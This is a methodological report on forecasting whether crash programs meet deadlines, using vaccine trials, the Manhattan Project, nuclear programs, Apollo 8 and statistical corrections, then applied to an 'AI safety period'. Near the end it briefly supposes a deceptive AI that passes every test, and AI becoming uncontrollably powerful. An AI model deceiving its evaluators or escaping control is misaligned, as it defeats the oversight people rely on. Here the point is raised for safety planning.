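Lo and colleagues give the best candidate-level rates for vaccines and other drugs against infectious diseases. They used commercial databases of clinical trials from January 2000 to January 2020. They define a program as one product for one disease, which this report calls a candidate.

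Lo and colleagues traced each candidate through three phases of trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 tests whether the product works, and phase 3 tries to confirm this in more people. The success rate is the share of candidates that went from phase 1 to approval in at least one country, excluding those still in progress. Companies don't always announce that they have given up on a candidate, so a list compiled from press releases would miss some failures. To catch these, Lo and colleagues counted a candidate as failed if nothing followed its last trial within 360 days for phase 1, 540 for phase 2 or 900 for phase 3.

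| | With a company involved | No company involved |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 39.6% | 6.8% |
| Other drugs against infections | 16.3% | 8.2% |

For comparison, the rate for all drugs with a company involved was 11 percent. The higher vaccine rate of 39.6 percent is an average over diseases with very different prospects. The rate was 79 percent for rotavirus and 54 percent for hepatitis B. Only 12 of the 27 disease categories had a company-backed vaccine candidate that was approved.

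The average also includes new versions of old products. Lo and colleagues mention that developers often swap a different virus into an established vaccine and skip phase 1 because the base is already known to be safe. About a third of the company-backed candidates were for respiratory infections, where such updates are common. Success with the latest flu vaccine is weak evidence of the chance of making the first vaccine against a new disease. The figures also exclude candidates that failed in the laboratory before reaching a trial.

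Some of the gap between 39.6 percent for company-backed vaccines and 6.8 percent for the rest may reflect selection on early results rather than a benefit of having a company in charge. A candidate counts as company-backed if a company took part at any stage. University scientists with a promising vaccine usually look for a company to pay for large trials, and if they find one, their candidate moves into the company-backed group. Candidates that no company wants stay in the other group. Combining the two groups avoids this problem and gives about 31 percent.

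None of these rates has a deadline, so a vaccine that took 15 years counts as much as one that took three. The rates are an approximate upper limit on how often the same candidates could have succeeded within a few months under ordinary conditions, but they can't be used as *p*(*m*).

### The 2020 forecasts of a COVID-19 vaccine

In the spring of 2020, these data could have supported almost any forecast, depending on the reference class. None of the three company-backed candidates with known outcomes for the earlier coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS had succeeded, which suggests pessimism, but three cases are weak evidence. Applying the general success rate of 39.6 percent to six independent candidates gives a 95 percent chance that at least one would eventually succeed. The usual comparison for speed was the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, which took about four years.

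Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, doubted that past vaccines were a good guide to such an unprecedented effort, so in late June 2020 they surveyed 28 specialists, mostly Canadian and American academics with a median of 25 years' experience. Carnegie Mellon University reported that the experts tended not to expect a vaccine for the general public before fall 2021, though they thought it could arrive in summer 2021 at best or take until 2022. US officials were talking about early 2021. According to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020), the median expert also saw a 40 percent chance that the first large trial to report results would not show that its vaccine worked.

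Pfizer announced in November 2020 that its vaccine was more than 90 percent effective. Vaccination of priority groups began in December, and every American adult was eligible by April 19, 2021. The April date is the fairer comparison with the forecasts, because the experts were asked about the general public. Their best case was a few months later than that date, and their central forecast was about half a year later.

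The Center for Global Development's *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (2020) came closer, but it was based on more information. Its researchers interviewed 16 experts and modeled each candidate's timeline separately. In October 2020 they put the chance of a vaccine by the end of April 2021 at 50 percent. Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 2, 2020.

One early success can't show that a 50 percent forecast was wrong, or that a 40 percent risk of failure in the first trial was too high. The timing errors are better evidence, because most of the experts erred in the same direction. They had spent their careers watching vaccine development under ordinary conditions, where companies wait for the results of one phase before paying for the next and don't build a factory until they are confident of approval. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, point out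 that research in a crisis has different aims, and that speed is among the most important.

The approval process shows how large the difference can be. Lo and colleagues allowed about 30 months between the end of phase 3 and a regulator's final decision before they counted a candidate as failed. Pfizer applied for emergency authorization on November 20, 2020, and received it 21 days later. Warp Speed also paid companies to manufacture doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. High infection rates that autumn let trials gather enough cases for a clear answer within months.

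A base rate from ordinary projects can mislead when those projects spent much of their time on waiting that money and priority can remove. A better estimate would divide the time past projects took into waiting and work, and shorten mainly the waiting. For the COVID-19 vaccines, there was a lot of waiting to remove, and much of the science was already in place (how much depends on when one dates the start of work on Moderna's vaccine). For HIV, faster approval wouldn't have helped, because there was nothing to approve.

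The 2020 vaccine forecasts are also weak evidence that experts are generally too pessimistic about timelines, because people cite them for their surprising outcome, which is selection on the outcome again. Chemists who expected to synthesize penicillin during the war were too optimistic by more than a decade, as were Heckler and the champions of the War on Cancer. A fair test of expert forecasts would collect the predictions made at the launch of every program on the list.

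## Deciding when a program's clock starts and stops

Each program on a compiler's list needs a start date and an end date before it can be used to estimate *p*(*m*), the chance of finishing within *m* months. Most programs have several candidates for both. The start could be when someone warns of a danger or an opportunity, when a leader authorizes work, when money arrives, or when staffing peaks. The end could be when the program first gets something to work or when it produces enough to be useful, though the threat may pass or someone may cancel the program before then.

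Every pairing of a start with an end gives a real duration, but the durations measure different things:

| Clock starts at | Clock stops at | What the duration measures |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | First working result | How long a society takes to answer a danger, including the time it spends deciding |
| First warning | Threat over | How much time there was altogether |
| Authorization | First working result | How long an emergency effort takes to show that its idea works |
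| Authorization | Usable at scale | How long an emergency effort takes to do what its sponsors wanted |
| Funding | Usable at scale | How long sponsors wait for what they paid for |
| Full staffing | First working result | How fast a complete team works |
| Authorization | Cancellation | How long sponsors persist with something that hasn't worked |

In the formula for *p*(*m*), *T* runs from the launch of an emergency effort to the completion of its task. The default start date should therefore be the authorization, the day someone able to commit exceptional money, people and priority did so. The default end date should be the day the program met its founders' stated goal. If they wanted enough penicillin for an army, the first patient's recovery is too early. The compiler can keep the other dates in extra columns for people with other questions.

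### Dating the Manhattan Project

All the dates below except the last come from the chronology in Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), a US Department of Energy history. The last comes from Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022).

| Starting event | Date | Months until the test of July 16, 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission | December 1938 | 79 |
| Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt | August 2, 1939 | 71 |
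| Roosevelt approves production of the bomb | January 19, 1942 | 42 |
| Roosevelt makes the Army responsible for building the plants | June 17, 1942 | 37 |
| Leslie Groves takes command | September 17, 1942 | 34 |
| Roosevelt approves detailed plans | December 28, 1942 | 31 |
| Number of workers peaks | June 1944 | 13 |

The longest duration is six times the shortest. Even the name "Manhattan Project" is ambiguous. Ord notes that people sometimes use it for the last three years and sometimes for all six and a half, so two writers can give very different durations while agreeing on the facts.

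The 29 months between Einstein's letter and Roosevelt's approval were mostly a time of indecision. Roosevelt set up a committee in October 1939, but Ord describes it as badly run and short of resources. When British scientists sent a report showing that a bomb was feasible, the committee's head, Lyman Briggs, filed it away without showing it to the American scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly in from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. Those months are good evidence of how slowly a government can respond to a warning, but they are of little use for estimating how long it takes to build a bomb once the government has decided to.

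A compiler could reasonably start the clock in September 1942 instead of January. Ord counts the period of major commitment from September, when Groves took over and the project received the highest priority rating for materials. That choice fits the definition of a crash program, which requires exceptional priority. The argument for January is that the later steps carried out Roosevelt's decision, and a program that had gone badly in the spring might never have reached them. Peak employment would be an even worse starting point than September, because nobody could identify the peak until the number of workers had begun to fall.

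The end date is less of a problem. The July test was the first working result, and the Army Air Forces dropped the first bomb on Japan three weeks later. But Germany had surrendered on May 7, ten weeks before the test, and Gosling writes that in 1944 an Allied mission had already dispelled fears of a German bomb. These events matter for deciding whether the project met its deadline, but they don't change *T*, so the compiler should record the deadline separately from the completion date.

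### Groundwork: what existed before the start

If the clock starts in January 1942, the project begins with some of the physics already done. By then physicists understood fission, had discovered plutonium and had shown that it could fission. They still had no working reactor, no useful quantity of bomb fuel and no bomb design.

Money is a poor measure of this groundwork. According to Ord, the American program spent $15 million before September 1942 and about $1.8 billion afterward, so less than 1 percent of the spending came in the first half of the period. But all of the project's scientific work cost only about 8 percent of the total. Ord distinguishes "insight," the sudden progress that a few talented people can make, from "grind," the steady progress that money and less skilled labor can buy. Insight was cheap, but no government could have quickly bought much more of it, because there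 were so few suitable scientists. A compiler should therefore describe the groundwork in words, listing what people already knew, had already built and still had to discover.

Apollo 8, on Collison's list, shows how much groundwork a short duration can leave out. Collison counts 134 days from August 9, 1968, when "NASA decided" that the flight should go to the moon, to the launch on December 21. According to NASA's *50 Years Ago*, George Low, the manager of the spacecraft program, proposed the idea to his director in Houston on August 9. The lunar lander was behind schedule, and Low wanted a useful flight to fill the gap. By the end of the day senior managers had found no insurmountable technical obstacle. They agreed to keep the plan secret, and made it conditional on the success of Apollo 7, which hadn't flown yet.

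Ten days later, the official plan was still for Apollo 8 to stay in Earth orbit, with more ambitious options open, according to a NASA document on American Spacecraft. The official chronology that Collison cites, on Apollo Explorer, describes a series of actions from August 9 to November 12 that led to the "eventual decision." *Chariots for Apollo*, another NASA history on Apollo Explorer, says that the acting administrator, Thomas Paine, approved the flight on November 11. NASA announced it the next day. Under the authorization rule, Apollo 8 therefore took 40 days.

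Both the 134-day and the 40-day figures start the clock after years of work on the moon program. By August 1968 the Saturn V rocket had already flown twice, although engineers still had to fix serious faults from the second flight. The spacecraft was ready for its first crewed flight, and the astronauts were in training. In May 1961, President John F. Kennedy had set the goal of a moon landing, about 91 months before Apollo 8 lifted off and 98 months before Apollo 11 landed. Apollo 8 is best treated as a change of plan inside a crash program. It is good evidence of how quickly an organization can redirect people and equipment it already has, but not of how quickly one could assemble them from scratch. Redirecting existing resources is also what Ajeya Cotra wants AI companies to do with AI labor.

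Moderna's vaccine is a similar case. Collison's dates give 311 days from the publication of the virus's genome on January 10, 2020, to the announcement on November 16 that the vaccine was 94.5 percent effective. Moderna was able to settle the vaccine's design in the first three days because much of the work was already done. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had published a way to stop the immune system from attacking synthetic mRNA in 2005, Moderna had been developing mRNA medicines since 2010, and researchers working on the related disease MERS had learned how to hold the coronavirus's surface protein in the right shape.

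Other dates would be just as defensible:

| Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Genome published, January 10, 2020 | First batch shipped for trials, February 24 | 45 |
| Genome published | Efficacy result, November 16 | 311 |
| Genome published | US emergency authorization, December 18 | 343 |
| Genome published | All American adults eligible for a vaccine, April 19, 2021 | 465 |

Someone estimating *p*(12) would count the vaccine as a success under any of the first three rows and a failure under the last. The government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020, so if the clock starts at authorization, the efficacy result took about six months. But Moderna was already testing the vaccine in people by then, so anyone who uses the six-month figure has to list the months before May as groundwork, along with the 15 years of research.

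Starting the clock at authorization and describing the earlier groundwork alongside it lets a reader see both how fast the emergency effort was and how much it inherited. Adding the groundwork to the duration, and saying that the vaccine took 15 years, would mix years of ordinary research with months of emergency work, and the total would not measure either one. It would also leave no clear starting point, since the same reasoning could date the Manhattan Project from the discovery of the electron.

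### Disagreements between datasets

Professional researchers don't agree on start dates either. R Documentation's page for the *nuclearWeaponStates* dataset says that most of the data aren't controversial, but that the dates when countries started their nuclear weapons programs are. The following table compares its dates with those of Jo and Gartzke and those of Hymans for the first three countries to get the bomb, giving each start year and then the number of calendar years to the first test.

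| | Jo and Gartzke | Hymans | R Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, tested in 1945 | 1942: 3 years | 1942: 3 years | 1942: 3 years |
| Soviet Union, tested in 1949 | 1943: 6 years | 1945: 4 years | 1945: 4 years |
| Britain, tested in 1952 | 1941: 11 years | 1946: 6 years | 1947: 5 years |
| Average | 6.7 years | 4.3 years | 4.0 years |

Jo and Gartzke date the start of the British program to October 1941, when the government launched a project code-named Tube Alloys. Britain later joined the Manhattan Project, and after the war the United States refused to share much of what the two countries had learned. R Documentation uses January 8, 1947, when the British government decided to build its own bomb. Choosing 1941 makes the war years part of one long British program, while choosing 1946 or 1947 makes them groundwork for a new one. The later dates seem better for a list of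 crash programs because, as Gosling says, wartime Britain didn't have the resources for a full program.

Jo and Gartzke start the Soviet clock in February 1943, when the State Defense Committee resolved to begin a weapons program, but Ord puts that effort at about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The program didn't get exceptional priority until August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, when Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge. The later date again fits the definition of a crash program better, provided that the compiler lists what Soviet spies had already learned as groundwork. Soviet physicists had learned about plutonium from the spies' reports, which also led them to a reactor design that didn't need enriched uranium.

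Start dates can also change which programs belong in a class. Leaving out Germany, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Japan began crash or near-crash programs during the war. Only the United States had its own bomb by the end of the war, a success rate of 25 percent. Under Hymans's dates, the Soviet Union and Britain are no longer clear wartime starts, so the rate rises to 50 percent even though no program's outcome has changed.

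End dates can be ambiguous too. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, but Jo and Gartzke don't count it as having nuclear weapons until 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly. India took anywhere from two years to 24, depending on whether the count starts with its first authorization in 1964 or its second in 1972, and whether it ends in 1974 or 1988. Hymans considers North Korea's 2006 test a failure, so he moved the end of its project to the 2009 test, which lengthened the project from 26 years to 29.

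No rule settles every disagreement over dates. Bleek publishes plausible alternative dates and notes where other scholars differ, which at least lets readers redo the calculation. A compiler who can't choose between two dates should run the estimate with each.

### Why late start dates favor successes

Some errors in start and stop dates cancel out over a long list of programs, but not those that depend on how well a program was going. Medical statisticians have studied a form of this problem called immortal time bias.

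*Immortal time bias in pharmaco-epidemiology* (2008) defines immortal time as a stretch of follow-up in which the researchers' definition of the treated group rules out the outcome. Catalog of Bias' *Immortal time bias* traces the earliest example to a 1972 critique of research on heart transplants. Patients who received a new heart seemed to live much longer than those who didn't. But a patient had to survive the wait for a donor to count as a recipient, and anyone who died waiting counted as untreated. The recipients were "immortal" during the wait, so crediting the transplant with that time would have made it look beneficial even if it did nothing. *Problem of immortal time bias in cohort studies* says this error always favors the treatment.

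This bias can be large. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* describes a reanalysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. An analysis that included immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, so treated patients seemed to die at little more than half the rate of the others. When the researchers aligned the start dates properly, the ratio was 1.12, with an uncertainty range that included no effect.

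Crash programs have immortal time if the compiler starts the clock at a sign of progress after authorization, such as the first construction work. Suppose leaders authorize 100 programs. Forty collapse within a year, before building anything. The other 60 start construction in month 12, and 30 of these reach their goal in month 30 and the rest fail.

| Clock starts at | Programs counted | Successes | Success rate | Finished within 24 months |
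|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0% |
| Construction | 60 | 30 | 50% | 50% |

Starting at construction removes the 40 early failures from the list and takes a year off every success. Jo and Gartzke come close to this for secret programs by starting the clock when nuclear activity noticeably increased. They had little choice, because outsiders often can't see anything earlier. Ord recounts that in 1940 Soviet scientists concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb because well-known physicists had stopped publishing. But a compiler who relies on visible activity should expect success rates to be too high and durations too short.

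The same bias can affect comparisons meant to show what makes programs succeed. If a researcher compares programs that received top priority with programs that never did, any that collapsed before officials would have given them priority will fall into the second group. Top priority will then seem to help even if it makes no difference. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* describes one remedy for studies of patients, which is to match each patient who starts treatment with one who is eligible at that moment but hasn't started, and to start both clocks then. The Manhattan Project received its top rating eight months after authorization, so it should be compared with a program that was still running eight months after its own authorization but had no top rating.

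Steno Aarhus (2023) describes another version, in which researchers follow treated patients from the start of treatment but untreated patients from diagnosis. Collison's comparison of two railways has this flaw. The clock for the French line from Paris to Lyon starts on April 30, 1976, when the government approved it, and stops 1,975 days later, when the line opened. The clock for the California line starts in September 1996, when the state formed an authority to plan it. Collison gives its estimated completion date as 2033, for a total of 37 years, nearly seven times as long as the French line took.

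A fairer start date for the Californian project is 2008, when voters approved a $9.95 billion bond for it, according to the California Senate Transportation Committee. From then to 2033 is 25 years, between four and five times the French duration. If both clocks start with planning instead, the French line took about 15 years, since French railway engineers began studying high-speed lines in the mid-1960s.

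California's line is extremely slow by any of these measures, so Collison's conclusion still holds. The expected end date has also changed since Collison wrote. The California High-Speed Rail Authority (2026) now plans to finish a first section between Merced and Bakersfield before extending it to the big cities. Railway News' *California High-Speed Rail 2026* (2026) says this section alone will open no earlier than 2033, and that builders had laid no track by early 2026. Railway Age's *California High-Speed Rail* reports a goal of connecting the northern and southern parts of the state by 2039. A duration that depends on a forecast isn't an observation, so a compiler can properly record only that the line was still unfinished 18 years after the vote.

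### Programs that stopped before anyone knew the result

The Californian line is an example of censoring, since it has neither opened nor failed. Five invented programs show why this matters and what to do about it:

| Program | What happened | Month |
|---|---|---|
| A | Finished | 8 |
| B | Finished | 20 |
| C | Halted by an outside event | 12 |
| D | Abandoned by its sponsors | 15 |
| E | Still unfinished when observation ended | 36 |

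What share of such programs finish by month 24? There are at least four ways to calculate it.

| Method | Calculation | Share finished by month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Count successes only | 2/2 | 100% |
| Count all cases | 2/5 | 40% |
| Censor both C and D | 1 − (4/5 × 1/2) | 60% |
| Censor C, count D's abandonment as final | 1/5 + (4/5 × 2/3 × 1/2) | 47% |

Counting only successes leaves A and B, both of which finished by month 24. Readers of Collison's page use this method without noticing.

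Counting all cases divides the same two successes by five programs. This treats C as a failure, although C might have finished by month 24 if nothing had interrupted it.

The third figure comes from the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to account for patients who drop out of a study. For each month in which a program finished, the method calculates the share of programs still running that finished that month. In month 8, all five were running and one finished, leaving 4/5 unfinished. C and D then dropped out of the count. In month 20, only B and E were running and B finished, leaving half of the 4/5, or 40 percent, unfinished and 60 percent finished.

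This method assumes that programs that stopped would have done as well as those that kept going. That may be reasonable for C, but it is much less reasonable for D, because sponsors usually abandon programs that are going badly. Censoring D in effect gives it a 50 percent chance of having finished by month 24.

The last calculation treats abandonment as a final outcome that rules out success. As before, 1/5 of the programs finish in month 8, and C leaves the count in month 12. In month 15 three programs are running and the sponsors abandon one, so 2/3 of the remaining 4/5, or 53 percent, is still running. Half of that, or 27 percent, finishes in month 20, which brings the total to 47 percent with the 20 percent from month 8. The same answer comes from counting C as a third of a success, because one of the three programs that outlasted it finished by month 24. Adding that third to the two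 programs that finished gives 2⅓ out of 5, or 47 percent.

The last of the four methods is best for most forecasts of a new program, because the new program's sponsors could also give up. It still requires a judgment about C. If the new program might suffer the same sort of interruption, the forecast should count that interruption as a final outcome, which returns the estimate to 40 percent.

E needs no special treatment here because it hadn't finished by month 24, even though nobody knows whether it ever will. It would become a censored case only if the question were about month 48. Long-running cases are therefore easier to handle when the deadline is short. Hymans lists Iran's nuclear project as unresolved after about a quarter of a century, but for *p*(12) it counts as a program that didn't finish in 12 months.

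Programs that stopped early are harder to classify. Iraq's crash program of August 1990, which American bombing interrupted after about five months, counts as not finished for *p*(3), but for *p*(12) it is a censored case with five months of observation. Even an air strike may not end a program. Hymans is cautious about declaring Syria's project over after Israel's 2007 strike, because Iraq rebuilt its own program after Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981.

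The compiler should classify these endings before calculating anything, using evidence about why each program stopped. Otherwise, their opinion of a program may influence whether they call it "interrupted" or "abandoned." Sometimes the two are hard to tell apart, as when a government cuts a struggling project's budget during a recession. With only five programs, reclassifying D alone changes the estimate by 13 percentage points.

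### The clock for the AI safety period

A forecaster has to measure the AI safety period by the same rules as the historical programs. If *p*(*m*) counts from authorization, then *m* is the time from the launch of the emergency effort to the end of the period. If the period lasts 12 months, but people take three months to agree that it has begun and two more to move staff and computers to safety work, the relevant figure is *p*(7). These delays can be long. Four months passed between the publication of the coronavirus genome and Operation Warp Speed, and 29 between Einstein's letter and Roosevelt's approval. The forecaster can instead use the whole 12 months with durations counted from the first warning, such as the Manhattan Project's 71 months. Combining the whole period with durations counted from authorization would make success look too likely.

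The event that starts the period needs a precise definition. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra's alarm sounds when AI has "fully or almost fully" automated research at the leading lab. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, whose views Rodriguez and Cox summarize, dates the takeoff from full automation, and his median estimate is that it will happen by the end of 2028. The gap between almost full and full automation might last a few weeks or most of the period.

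Starting the period only when AI becomes good at safety research would be a mistake, and another case of immortal time bias. If AI systems turned out to be useful only for improving AI, the dangerous months would pass without the period ever starting, and the forecast would leave out the worst outcomes.

Recognizing the opening while it is happening would be difficult. Cotra doesn't think scores on standard tests will persuade anyone, because AI systems keep reaching the top of each test without becoming an obvious threat. A more informative measure would be the share of changes to a company's software that AI both wrote and reviewed. The clearest would be an observed increase in how fast the company makes discoveries, which Cotra calls "a very late but also very clear signal." Companies have commercial reasons to keep that rate secret, and a leading company might not release its best systems.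 Cotra would like companies to report their highest internal test scores every three months, whether or not they have a new product. Rumors from employees might reach other researchers in San Francisco, but Cotra doubts they would justify costly action by governments.

METR's investigation of Anthropic in October 2026 supplied evidence of roughly this kind, but researchers still disagreed about what it implied. A practical rule would be to start the period when an outside evaluator with access to a leading company first reports that AI does nearly all of the company's research. That date will probably be later than the true one, for the same reason that Jo and Gartzke's dates for secret programs are late. The forecaster can allow for this by subtracting the expected delay from the time available.

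The closing event is harder to observe. Cotra treats the opportunity as lasting until AI systems are uncontrollably powerful or have created unacceptable risk. Historians can date Germany's surrender to the day, but people might not notice until later that they had lost the ability to control AI. A forecaster should therefore end the period at an earlier, visible event, such as a company's decision to let AI systems approve most of the work on their own successors. After that, people could no longer count on checking a safety method before depending on it. If governments agreed to slow AI development, the closing date would come later, and the forecaster would need *p*(*m*) for a longer period.

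An estimate also has to define when the safety work is finished. The first working result might come when a method makes today's AI systems behave honestly in tests, but the method would be usable at scale only when companies apply it to the systems that are about to become dangerous. Covid vaccines took about five months to get from the first stage to the second, measured from Moderna's efficacy result to the day every American adult was eligible. Software can spread faster, although companies in a race may hesitate to adopt a method that slows them down.

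People may also think the work is complete when it isn't. In August 1944 Vannevar Bush told the Army's chief of staff that a uranium bomb would almost certainly be ready by August 1, 1945, and he was right to within a week. He could be that precise partly because he knew what a finished bomb would have to do. In July 1945 everyone at the test site could see that the plutonium bomb had worked. A deceptive AI system, however, might pass every test its developers gave it, leading them to stop the clock too early.

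## Weighting the cases

Once every program on a list has start and end dates, a compiler can give each a score of 1 if it reached its goal within *m* months and 0 if it didn't. The simplest estimate of *p*(*m*) is the average of these scores, which counts every program equally. Equal weighting is hard to defend if one program closely resembles the new effort and another barely does, or if five of the programs belonged to the same war.

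A compiler can give each program a case weight that reflects how closely it resembles the target, how likely it was to reach the list, how far it shares causes with other programs, and how good the evidence about it is.

### Where the weights come from

People mostly weight cases by similarity to the target effort, usually without saying how they judge it. A compiler should list the features that matter, describe the target by those features, and score every program from documents that predate its outcome. Suppose the target effort will redirect existing staff, has less than a year, and faces a problem whose principles nobody yet understands. The decision to send Apollo 8 to the moon matches on staffing and time but not on the state of knowledge, because NASA already understood spaceflight. The wartime attempt to synthesize penicillin matches on staffing and the state of knowledge, because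 companies already employed the chemists and nobody knew the molecule's structure, but it had years to run. If each mismatch halves the weight, both programs get 0.5, although Apollo 8 succeeded and the penicillin effort failed.

It is difficult to score programs without regard to outcomes when everyone knows how Apollo ended. One person can describe each program's position when it began, leaving out its name and outcome, and another can score it from that description. Scorers will still recognize the most famous programs, but a good list should consist mostly of programs they have never heard of.

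When programs have unequal chances of being recorded, the standard correction is to weight each one by the inverse of its chance. A failure with one chance in 20 of being listed therefore counts as 20 failures. In the earlier example of 100 programs, where successes had an 80 percent chance of being listed and failures 5 percent, each listed success gets a weight of 1.25 and each listed failure a weight of 20. The 24 listed successes then count as 30 and the 3.5 listed failures as 70, which restores the true success rate of 30 percent.

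Weighting gives the same answer as the selection formula, but it also lets the chance of inclusion vary from one failure to the next. A failure as public as the Superconducting Super Collider should get a weight near 1, while a classified project might need 20 or more. But the compiler has to guess these chances. If the failures in the example had received a weight of 10 instead of 20, the estimate would have been 46 percent.

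Programs that belonged to one war or one government aren't independent, because they shared leaders, budgets and enemies, and often ended together. If *g* programs have outcomes with an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

*g* / (1 + (*g* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. Six programs with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 cases, so each should get a weight of about 0.29. Nobody has measured this correlation for crash programs. At 0.2 the six would be worth three cases, and at 0.8 only 1.2. A compiler who doesn't want to guess can instead remove one whole war or government at a time and see how far the estimate moves.

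Weighting by quality of evidence needs the most care. If it is unclear how a program ended, the compiler can enter an outcome of 0.5 and leave the weight unchanged. For a program that may not belong on the list, the weight can be the probability that it does. Syria's nuclear project might get a weight of 0.5 because nobody is sure what it was for. A general rule that gives less weight to poorly documented programs is risky, since failures tend to leave fewer records. Such a rule could remove most of the weight of 20 that the classified project received for being hard to find, because the project is also hard to study.

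A program's final weight is the product of its separate weights. For example, a program with a likeness of 0.5, a recording weight of 4, a weight of 0.5 because another program nearly duplicates it, and a quality weight of 0.8 has a final weight of 0.5 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8.

### Five cases

If *w* is a program's weight and *y* is its outcome, the weighted success rate is

*r* = Σ*wy* / Σ*w*

and the effective number of cases is

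*n* = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

Here are five invented programs, two of which met the deadline:

| Program | Outcome (*y*) | Weight (*w*) | *wy* | *w*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| E | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Total | 2 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.02 |

With equal weights, the success rate is 2/5, or 40 percent. The weighted rate is 1.3/2.8, or 46 percent. The unequal weights reduce the effective number of cases from 5 to 2.8²/2.02, or about 3.9.

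The effective number measures how evenly the weight is spread, not whether the programs are relevant. Five programs that barely resemble the target, each with a weight of 0.1, still count as five cases. The formula also treats the programs as independent. If several share causes, the compiler should first combine them into a single case with their average outcome and total weight.

Correcting for missing failures can shrink the effective sample much more. In the example of 100 programs, the list held 27.5 programs on average, but weights of 1.25 and 20 reduce the effective number to seven, because three or four failures carry 70 percent of the weight. The correction removes the bias, but the estimate then depends heavily on those few programs.

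With so few cases, it makes sense to pull the result toward a broader base rate. If *b* is that base rate and *k* is the number of cases it should count for, the estimate becomes

(*nr* + *kb*) / (*n* + *k*)

A uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely in advance, is equivalent to setting *b* at 50 percent and *k* at 2. For the five programs, it gives (3.9 × 0.46 + 1)/5.9, or 48 percent. Few people believe in a uniform prior. If crash programs in general met such deadlines 20 percent of the time, and the estimator gave that rate the weight of five cases, the estimate would fall to 32 percent.

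Both figures are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the success rate runs from 13 to 84 percent with the uniform prior, and from 7 to 63 percent with the prior of 20 percent. These intervals are approximate because they treat the weighted successes and failures as fractional counts in a beta distribution. An interval of about ten points either side of 50 percent would require more than 90 effective cases, but Jo and Gartzke's list of nuclear programs has 24 entries, even with restarts counted separately.

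The intervals also don't account for uncertainty about dates and weights. Program A carries more than a third of the total weight. If a different start date made it miss the deadline, the weighted rate would fall from 46 percent to 11 percent. If the compiler excluded it for not being a crash program, the rate would be 17 percent.

### Case-based decision theory

The idea of weighting past cases by similarity has a formal theory behind it. In 1995 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) proposed that people facing uncertainty decide at least partly by recalling how each option worked out in similar situations. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002), in *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory*, describe a case as a small story with three parts: someone faced a problem, chose an act and got a result. In the simplest version of the theory, an act *a* receives the score

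*U*(*a*) = Σ *s*(*p*, *q*) *u*(*r*)

The sum covers the past cases in which someone chose *a*. Here *p* is the present problem, *q* is the past problem, *s* is the similarity between them, and *u*(*r*) is the value of the result *r*.

Suppose a planner is choosing between a central laboratory and contracts with companies. The planner remembers one central laboratory that produced a result worth 10, in a situation with a similarity of 0.6 to the present one, and another that produced a result worth −4, in a situation with a similarity of 0.9. Multiplying each result by its similarity and adding the products gives the laboratory a score of 6 − 3.6, or 2.4. The planner remembers only one use of contracts, which produced a result worth 5 in a situation with a similarity of 0.5, so contracts score slightly higher, at 2.5.

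An act that nobody has tried scores zero because it has no past results to add up. A planner who follows the theory will therefore keep using a method with a mildly positive record rather than try a new one, but will drop the method if its record turns negative. Gilboa and Schmeidler connect this with satisficing, or settling for what is good enough. In an extension, they let similarity apply to a problem and an act together. Driving on the left in New York can then resemble driving on the right in London, and a planner can judge an untried act by the record of a similar one.

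These scores rank acts. Dividing a score by the total similarity gives a probability, the weighted success rate *r*. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, explain this with a patient, Mary, who asks a physician how likely an operation is to succeed. The physician could quote the success rate for all earlier patients, which ignores their differences, or the rate for those who match Mary on everything, but there may be none. Similarity weights allow any compromise between the two. Equal weights give the overall rate, and giving weight only to perfect matches gives the rate for those matches.

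Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005) show in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* why someone might feel bound to use a formula of this kind. They assume that the order of the cases doesn't matter, and that merging two sets of cases produces a probability between those that each set supports alone. Together with a technical condition, these assumptions imply that a person's beliefs are a similarity-weighted average. The proof needs at least three possible outcomes, such as finishing on time, finishing late and never finishing. A separate proof covers two outcomes.

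The theorem says nothing about which weights to use. Gilboa and colleagues would estimate them from the data. They predict each past case from all the others, and choose the importance of each feature so that the squared errors are as small as possible. This could work for a hospital with thousands of patients. With 20 crash programs and six features, it would mostly fit accidents of history, so a compiler has to set the weights by judgment. (The method also has a logical difficulty, which its inventors admit. Learning the weights from the data violates the assumption about merging that justified the formula.)

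Billot and colleagues warn that the formula works poorly with very few cases. If a list contains one program and it succeeded, the program's weight cancels out and the weighted rate is 100 percent. Giving the Manhattan Project a low weight therefore doesn't help someone who thinks it is only slightly relevant to AI safety but has no other case in mind, unless the formula also includes a prior.

The formula also can't extrapolate a trend. Gilboa and colleagues imagine cases in which the rate is 10 percent when some feature has a value of 1, 20 percent at 2, 30 percent at 3 and 40 percent at 4. For a new case with a value of 5, most people would say 50 percent, but a weighted average can't exceed 40 percent. This matters if AI systems do most of the work in the AI safety period, because no past program had that kind of labor, so weighting past programs differently can't show what it adds.

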